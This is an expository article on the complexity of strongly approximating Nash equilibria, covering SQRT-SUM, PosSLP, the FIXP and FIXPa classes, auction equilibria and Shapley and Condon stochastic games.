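An ε-Nash equilibrium may be far from every exact equilibrium. Strong approximation means finding a strategy profile whose probabilities are all within ε of those in a single exact equilibrium. For games with three or more players, Etessami and Yannakakis prove that this is at least as hard as two old problems in exact arithmetic, even when ε is almost 1/2. Neither problem is known to be in NP, so a proof that strong approximation is in PPAD would be a breakthrough on both.

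### Sums of square roots

An instance of SQRT-SUM consists of positive integers d₁, …, dₙ and k, and the question is whether

√d₁ + √d₂ + … + √dₙ ≤ k.

The problem arises when we check whether the length of a route through points with integer coordinates is within a given limit, because the length of each leg is a square root.

The problem is difficult when the sum is very close to k. For example, √3 + √20 + √23 is about 11.000018, so for k = 11 the answer is "no", but four decimal places are not enough to show this. Computing more digits is quick, but nobody knows how many digits are enough in general.

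Elder (2026) points out in *Square-root comparison, Turnpike, and exact semidefinite feasibility* that equality is easy to detect, because the sum can equal k only if every dᵢ is a perfect square. If every other sum were proven to differ from k by at least 2^(−p), where p is a known polynomial in the length of the input, an algorithm could compare the sum with k by computing slightly more than p bits. No such bound is known, and on 25 November 2026 Elder called deciding the comparison in polynomial time a longstanding open problem.

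OpenAI's new algorithm for linear programming does not settle it either. SQRT-SUM is equivalent to finding numbers xᵢ ≥ √dᵢ whose sum is at most k. These inequalities are linear, but they contain the square roots in question. The equivalent conditions xᵢ² ≥ dᵢ and xᵢ ≥ 0 contain only integers, but they are not all linear. OpenAI's paper extends the algorithm to some constraints of this type, but Elder shows that the extension applies directly only when n = 1.

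SQRT-SUM is not known to have a polynomial-time algorithm, or even to be in NP. *Convexity is overrated* (2026) proves that finding shortest paths on the surface of a four-dimensional polytope is at least as hard as SQRT-SUM, and notes that its reduction does not assume that SQRT-SUM is in NP.

### The sign of a number given by a circuit

PosSLP is the problem of deciding whether an arithmetic circuit computes a positive integer. The circuit, also called a straight-line program (SLP), has the inputs 0 and 1 and gates for addition, subtraction and multiplication. Repeated squaring can make the integer exponentially long, so writing it out can take exponential time.

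Testing whether the output is 0 is easier, because an algorithm can replace every intermediate result with its remainder after division by a random prime, and a nonzero output rarely leaves remainder 0. However, this method cannot determine the output's sign.

PosSLP also measures the power of exact arithmetic. Etessami and Yannakakis cite a theorem by Allender and colleagues about a hypothetical computer that adds, multiplies, divides and compares fractions of any length in one step each. The yes-or-no problems that this computer can solve in polynomial time are exactly those that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time with a subroutine for PosSLP. SQRT-SUM is one of these problems.

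Allender and colleagues also placed both problems in the counting hierarchy. Its first level, PP, contains the problems that ask whether more than half of all strings of a given length pass an efficient test. At each further level, the test may use a subroutine for the previous level. *∃ℝ ⊆ CH* (Meiburg 2026), which ChatGPT wrote almost entirely, lowers the bound by showing that a randomized polynomial-time algorithm with a subroutine for PP can solve both problems. Since PP contains NP, this still does not show that either problem is in NP.

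### A game that evaluates a circuit

Etessami and Yannakakis turn a PosSLP circuit into a game whose only equilibrium contains the circuit's values as probabilities. Probabilities must lie between 0 and 1, so they first change the circuit to keep all its values in that range.

Let N be its output. The new circuit computes 2N − 1, which is positive if N is positive and negative otherwise, but never 0. It represents every intermediate result as a difference of two non-negative numbers, which it computes separately. For example,

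(a − b)(c − d) = (ac + bd) − (ad + bc),

so multiplying two differences takes only additions and multiplications. The circuit now has two outputs, and the question is which is larger. If N = 2 · 2 − 3, for instance, 2N − 1 becomes 8 − 7, and the outputs are 8 and 7.

The numbers may still be huge. If the longest chain of gates has length d, no number exceeds 2^(2^(d−1)). The circuit therefore starts with 1/2 and squares it d times to obtain t = 2^(−2^d), then replaces each number a with a · t. Adding two scaled numbers preserves the factor t, but multiplying them produces t², so the circuit divides each product by t. In the example, d = 4, so t = 1/65,536 and the outputs become 8/65,536 and 7/65,536.

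The game performs each operation with a small group of three players, based on a construction by Bubelis. Each has the strategies 0 and 1. The main player receives nothing for playing 0. For playing 1, this player receives c₀ if the first helper plays 0 and c₁ if the first helper plays 1. Let ξ be the probability with which the main player plays 0. The helpers' payoffs ensure that, in equilibrium, the first helper plays 0 exactly ξ times as often as 1. The main player's expected payoff from playing 1 is then

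(c₀ξ + c₁) / (1 + ξ).

Suppose that c₁ is negative and c₀ + c₁ is positive. If the expected payoff were positive, the main player would always play 1, so ξ would be 0 and the expected payoff would be c₁, which is negative. If the expected payoff were negative, the main player would always play 0, so ξ would be 1 and the expected payoff would be (c₀ + c₁)/2, which is positive. Both cases contradict the assumed sign, so the expected payoff is 0 and ξ = −c₁/c₀.

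To divide a by b, for example, the game needs c₀ = b and c₁ = −a, and to multiply them it needs c₀ = 1 and c₁ = −ab. The payoff table cannot contain coefficients that depend on a and b, because a and b are not known yet. But other players use certain strategies with probabilities a and b. If the main player loses 1 whenever opponents use both of those strategies, the expected loss is ab. The two strategies must belong to different opponents so that the choices are independent.

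Etessami and Yannakakis use ten players for the whole circuit, because separate players for every gate would make the payoff table exponentially large. Three main players each have a block of two strategies for every gate, and two helpers have similar blocks. Each of these five plays a version of matching pennies against one of the other five players, which forces it to use all its blocks equally often. Another transformation reduces the ten players to three. In the only equilibrium of the resulting game, two particular strategies have probabilities proportional to the two outputs.

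### A bet on the larger output

A fourth player bets on which of these two strategies is more likely. The bet pays 1 if the chosen strategy is played and 0 otherwise. It does not affect the first three players' payoffs, so their only equilibrium is unchanged. The fourth player's best reply is to always bet on the more likely strategy. In equilibrium, the fourth player bets on the first strategy with probability 1 if N is positive and 0 if it is not.

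Suppose an algorithm finds this probability to within 0.49. An answer of 0.49 or less means the true probability is 0, and an answer of 0.51 or more means it is 1. Any constant error below 1/2 is therefore small enough to solve PosSLP.

The same approach works for SQRT-SUM. Bubelis's construction can find the root of a higher-degree polynomial if the helpers have more strategies, and √a is the root of x² − a between 0 and 1. If the sum of the square roots equals k, the fourth player is indifferent, but one can rule this case out beforehand by checking for perfect squares.

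If strong approximation were in PPAD, a sufficiently close profile would be a short proof of the correct answer, whether "yes" or "no". SQRT-SUM and PosSLP would then both lie in NP and coNP.

Etessami and Yannakakis also prove the result for three players, with the probability in question either 0 or at least 1 − ε, for any constant ε > 0 chosen in advance. The problem remains hard even if the game is known to have a single equilibrium in which every player uses all their strategies, although the probability is then only close to 0 or 1. So the difficulty does not come from choosing among several equilibria or finding out which strategies the players use.

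Market prices behave in the same way. Etessami and Yannakakis consider exchange economies whose excess demand has an explicit algebraic formula. Even if such an economy has only one equilibrium, deciding whether the price of a good is close to 0 or close to 1 is as hard as the two arithmetic problems. The link to fixed points is a formula that turns any map f of the price simplex into an excess demand function:

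g(p) = f(p) − λp, with λ = (p · f(p)) / (p · p),

where the dot adds up the products of corresponding coordinates. The definition of λ gives p · g(p) = 0, which is Walras' law. In equilibrium, f(p) = λp. Since the coordinates of p and of f(p) both sum to 1, λ must be 1, so p is a fixed point of f.

### A tiny incentive at distance 1

Corollary 11 in Etessami and Yannakakis describes how far an ε-Nash equilibrium can be from an exact one, even for an extremely small ε. A small version of the game with a bet illustrates this.

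Squaring 1/2 five times gives

1/4, 1/16, 1/256, 1/65,536 and 2^(−32).

The three-player game for this circuit has only one equilibrium. In it, some strategy s has a probability that is positive but below 2^(−32), because the game divides the circuit's values by a number greater than 1. Now suppose we add a fourth player with two options, A and B. Option A gives a payoff of 1 if s is played and 0 otherwise, while B always gives 0. Since A has a slightly higher expected payoff, the fourth player chooses A with probability 1 in the only equilibrium of the four-player game.

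Suppose the fourth player switches to B while the others keep their strategies. The first three players still have nothing to gain by changing strategy, because the bet does not affect them. The fourth could gain less than 2^(−32), or about a quarter of a billionth, by switching back to A. The new profile is an ε-Nash equilibrium with ε below 2^(−32), but its probability of A differs from that in the only equilibrium by 1, the largest difference possible.

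Each additional squaring makes the circuit one gate longer but doubles the number of zeros after the binary point. With twenty squarings, the fourth player would gain less than 2^(−1,048,576). In general, ε can be so small that writing it down takes exponentially more bits than writing down the game. The repeated-squaring map in the section "Almost fixed points and points near a fixed point" behaves the same way, but here the map is Nash's function for an ordinary finite game.

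### The classes FIXP and FIXPa

PPAD is therefore unlikely to be the right class for strong approximation. Etessami and Yannakakis introduced FIXP, the class of search problems that reduce to finding an exact fixed point of a map given by an arithmetic circuit. The circuit may use rational constants, the four arithmetic operations, maximum, and minimum.

Exact fixed points are often irrational, so a reduction cannot rely on an ordinary algorithm to convert one solution into another. FIXP reductions instead use a simple conversion in which each coordinate of a solution to the original problem equals a · y + b, where y is a single coordinate of the fixed point and a and b are rational numbers computable in polynomial time. An approximation of y then gives an approximation of the original coordinate.

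FIXPa is the corresponding class for strong approximation. The tolerance ε is part of the input, and an answer is a rational point within ε of an exact solution.

Etessami and Yannakakis prove that finding a Nash equilibrium of a game with three or more players is complete for FIXP, and that approximating one is complete for FIXPa. Every problem in these classes therefore reduces to the corresponding problem for three-player games. Adding square and higher roots to the circuits that define FIXP does not enlarge the class, and circuits with only addition, multiplication and maximum are enough to define it.

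The best upper bound they knew was PSPACE, which follows from a binary search. The search starts with a box that contains the whole domain and repeatedly halves it, keeping a half that contains a fixed point. A box contains a fixed point exactly when a certain system of polynomial equations and inequalities, with one unknown for every gate, has a real solution, and this can be decided in PSPACE. In d dimensions, locating a fixed point to within ε takes about d · log₂(1/ε) of these decisions.

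Meiburg proves that such questions lie in the fourth level of the counting hierarchy. OpenAI released a similar proof on 6 October 2026, but it places them at a higher level. The halving argument then solves every problem in FIXPa in polynomial time, given a subroutine for problems in the fourth level. This improves on the PSPACE bound, because PSPACE contains the whole counting hierarchy, but it gives no practical algorithm.

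### Auctions with irrational equilibria

Several papers from 2026 show that other equilibrium problems are as hard as the three-player Nash problem. These problems arise in second-price auctions, where the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. Software adjusts each advertiser's bids to meet a financial constraint.

In throttling, each advertiser has fixed bids and a budget, and the software chooses the probability θ that the advertiser takes part in the auctions. Let P be the advertiser's expected payment when taking part. In equilibrium, θP is at most the budget, and θ is 1 if θP is less than the budget.

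Suppose that two advertisers each have a budget of 1. For each of them there is one item on which they bid 2 and a third party, who always takes part, bids 1. There is another item on which they bid 2 and the other advertiser bids 1. When the first advertiser takes part, the expected payment is 1 + θ₂, because the price of the second item is 1 only if the other advertiser is present. On the items where the first advertiser has the lower bid, there is never anything to pay. The equilibrium conditions are therefore

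θ₁ = 1/(1 + θ₂) and θ₂ = 1/(1 + θ₁).

The only solution is θ₁ = θ₂ = (√5 − 1)/2, about 0.618, so the equilibrium is irrational even though all bids and budgets are whole numbers.

Shimizu (2026), in *FIXP-Completeness in Second-Price Auctions*, uses reciprocals like these to prove that exact throttling equilibria are FIXP-complete. The proof starts from circuits with loops whose gates compute either 1/(1 + τx), for a fixed rational τ > 0, or a linear expression cut off at 0 and 1. The algebraic reason that reciprocals can replace multiplication is that

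1/x − 1/(x + 1) = 1/(x² + x).

Taking the reciprocal again and subtracting x gives x², and products can be computed from squares using 2ab = (a + b)² − a² − b². Shimizu points out that the second-price rule alone could not produce squares or products, because the second-highest bid is a combination of maxima and minima and so is piecewise linear in the bids. The nonlinear relations must therefore come from the equilibrium conditions.

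The same framework covers two models of pacing, in which the software multiplies all of an advertiser's bids by a single factor. In one, the advertiser's total payment may not exceed the total value of what they win. In the other, advertisers have budgets and compete for ranked positions in shopping results. *On the Complexity of Exact Autobidding Equilibria* proves that computing an exact equilibrium is FIXP-complete for throttling, for these two pacing models, and for ranked positions with a limit on payments relative to value. It also proves that finding factors or participation probabilities within a given ε of an exact equilibrium is FIXPa-complete in all four models. For throttling, this holds even if no advertiser bids on more than four items.

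A small change to a model can change the complexity class of computing its exact equilibria. In ordinary second-price auctions with budgets, computing an exact pacing equilibrium is PPAD-complete, because there is always an equilibrium made up of rational numbers of polynomial length. Replacing the budget with a limit on payments relative to value makes the exact problem FIXP-complete. For the Hylland–Zeckhauser market, Shimizu notes that computing an exact equilibrium is in FIXP but that nobody has shown it to be FIXP-hard.

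The same division between two players and three or more appears in games with several moves. *The Complexity of Proper Equilibrium in Extensive-Form and Polytope Games* (Zhang, Anagnostides and colleagues, 2026) studies proper equilibria, a stricter kind of Nash equilibrium which assumes that players make worse mistakes less often. In multi-move games, finding a proper equilibrium is PPAD-complete for two players, and approximating one is FIXPa-complete for three or more. If the strategy sets are arbitrary polytopes, the problem is NP-hard even for two players.

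### Piecewise-linear maps

For some families of maps, an exact fixed point can be found from a point with a small enough residual. Etessami and Yannakakis prove that finding exact fixed points is in PPAD for piecewise-linear maps whose pieces have short descriptions. They also show that PPAD equals the part of FIXP whose circuits use only addition, maximum and multiplication by rational constants.

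These maps are easier because the smallest residual on any one piece is the optimal value of a linear program with short coefficients. That value is a rational number of polynomial length, so it is either 0 or at least 2^(−p) for some polynomial p. If a weak fixed point has a residual below 2^(−p), the smallest residual on its piece must therefore be 0, and linear programming finds an exact fixed point there.

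Under the map x + 0.001(1 − x) on [0, 1], the point 0 is almost fixed, but the actual fixed point is far away, at 1. Because the map has a single linear piece, solving one linear equation finds the fixed point. This method is not available for a map built by repeated squaring.

### Two-player games

Etessami and Yannakakis prove that for every two-player game and every rational δ > 0, there is an ε of polynomial length such that every ε-Nash equilibrium is within δ of an exact equilibrium.

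In a two-player game, the expected payoff of a pure strategy is linear in the opponent's probabilities, so once we know which strategies each player uses, the equilibrium conditions are linear equations and inequalities. With three players, the expected payoff contains products of the two opponents' probabilities, so we can construct a game whose equilibrium conditions square a number repeatedly.

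A two-player game can still contain small incentives, but they must appear in the payoff table. Suppose that one of a player's strategies always has payoff 1 and another always has payoff 1 − 2^(−32). Playing the worse strategy lowers the payoff by only 2^(−32) but is at distance 1 from the equilibrium. Writing down its payoff takes about 32 bits. An incentive of 2^(−1,048,576) would take more than a million bits, whereas the game with repeated squaring produces it in only twenty steps.

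### Shapley's stochastic games

Shapley introduced stochastic games in 1953. Two players move through a set of states. In each state both choose an action at the same time, and their choices determine a payment from one to the other and the probabilities of the next state. The game ends with positive probability after every step, which has the same effect as discounting later payments. The value of a state is the expected total payment that the first player can guarantee from there.

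Here is a game with one state. Each player chooses left or right:

- If the choices differ, the first player receives 1 and the game ends.
- If both choose right, nobody pays and the game ends.
- If both choose left, a fair coin decides whether they play again or the game ends without a payment.

Let x be the value. If both choose left, the first player can expect x/2. Suppose that the first player chooses left with probability p. The expected payment is p · x/2 + (1 − p) if the second player chooses left, and p if the second player chooses right. The best choice of p makes these equal, which gives a value of p = 1/(2 − x/2). So x must satisfy

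x = 1/(2 − x/2), or x² − 4x + 2 = 0,

and the solution between 0 and 1 is 2 − √2, about 0.586.

For such games, the map whose fixed point is the vector of values is a contraction, because changes in the estimated future values are weighted by the probability that the game continues. In the example this probability is at most 1/2, so any estimate is within twice its residual of the true value. Applying the map to 0 three times gives 0.5833, which has a residual of about 0.0020 and an error of about 0.0025. The probability of stopping can be exponentially small, but it has polynomially many bits, so the contraction bound still reduces strong approximation to weak approximation. Approximating the values is therefore in PPAD.

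Comparing a value with a threshold is harder. Etessami and Yannakakis prove that deciding whether the first player can guarantee at least r is as hard as SQRT-SUM. An approximation does not settle the question when the value is extremely close to r, and the values can contain sums of many square roots.

### Condon's simple stochastic games

In the simple stochastic games that Condon introduced, a token moves along the arrows of a graph, and its current node determines whether the first player, the second player or chance chooses the next arrow. The first player wins if the token reaches a particular kind of final node. The value of a node is the probability that the first player wins from there if both players play optimally.

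The values are a fixed point of a map F that replaces each node's value by the maximum, the minimum or the weighted average of its successors' values, depending on who decides there. As with branching processes, starting from 0 and applying F repeatedly soon makes the residual fairly small. Etessami and Yannakakis point out that this does not help to find the values, even to within a constant error.

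A game of pure chance shows why. Number the nodes from 0 to 20. At each node below 20, a fair coin moves the token to the next node on heads and back to node 0 on tails. The first player wins at node 20. Since twenty heads in a row must occur sooner or later, the value of every node is 1. Now give node i the number 2^(−(20−i)), so that node 0 has 2^(−20), node 19 has 1/2 and node 20 has 1. For every node i below 20,

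F(x)ᵢ = (x₀ + xᵢ₊₁)/2 = 2^(−21) + xᵢ.

No coordinate moves by more than 2^(−21), which is less than one in two million. But someone who read x₀ as a probability would think the first player has about one chance in a million of winning from node 0, when that player is certain to win.

In Shapley's example, the residual limits the error because the game soon ends. Here a player can wait a long time for a decisive event, so the error can be large even if the residual is small at every node. Finding the exact values is still in PPAD because F is piecewise linear.

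Yannakakis wrote in 2008 that deciding whether a value is at least 1/2 is in both NP and coNP, and that membership in P was a well-known open problem. Later work has come closer to a polynomial-time algorithm. *A Polynomial Algorithm for Stochastic Mean-Payoff Games with a Fixed Number of Random Positions* (2026) cites a deterministic quasi-polynomial-time algorithm for turn-based games whose payoff is the average reward per step. Condon's games are a special case, since one can pay the first player 1 per step forever after a win and 0 otherwise.

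### Which approximation to look for

For stochastic games and branching processes, the goal is to know a value or a probability, so the approximation must be close to it. For games and markets, both kinds of approximation are meaningful, and researchers give different reasons for preferring one or the other.

One view is that players respond only to incentives. If no player can gain more than a trillionth of a cent by changing strategy, nobody has a practical reason to do so, and the profile can persist whether or not an exact equilibrium is nearby. Scarf implicitly argues along these lines that weak approximations are good enough for many economic applications. Etessami and Yannakakis also accept that ε-Nash equilibria are interesting for this reason.

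They argue for strong approximation on the grounds that an equilibrium is meant to predict what players will do. If the prediction involves irrational numbers, they say, one should approximate them as one approximates π, by giving numbers that are correct to a certain precision. They compare an ε-Nash equilibrium to a physical system that is slightly off balance but may be far from any true equilibrium.

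In the four-player game, the exact equilibrium predicts that the fourth player will choose A, but both A and B are compatible with an ε-Nash equilibrium for ε = 2^(−32), so weak approximation does not determine which option the player will choose. Similarly, in a market, nearly balanced supply and demand may not determine whether a good is almost free or accounts for almost the entire sum of all prices.

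But a tiny change in the payoffs would change the exact prediction in this game. If B's payoff were 2^(−32) instead of 0, B would become the better option, and the fourth player would choose it in the only equilibrium. No one can measure people's preferences that precisely, so an analyst could not tell which game describes the real situation, or which exact equilibrium to predict.

This objection is convincing when payoffs are rough estimates of what people want. It is weaker when the rules fix the payoffs exactly, as in a game played for stated sums of money, or when the analyst wants to compute the equilibrium of a model. An analyst with a weak approximation can still report how little each player would gain by deviating, but cannot treat the probabilities in the profile as estimates of equilibrium probabilities without a further argument, such as the bound for two-player games.
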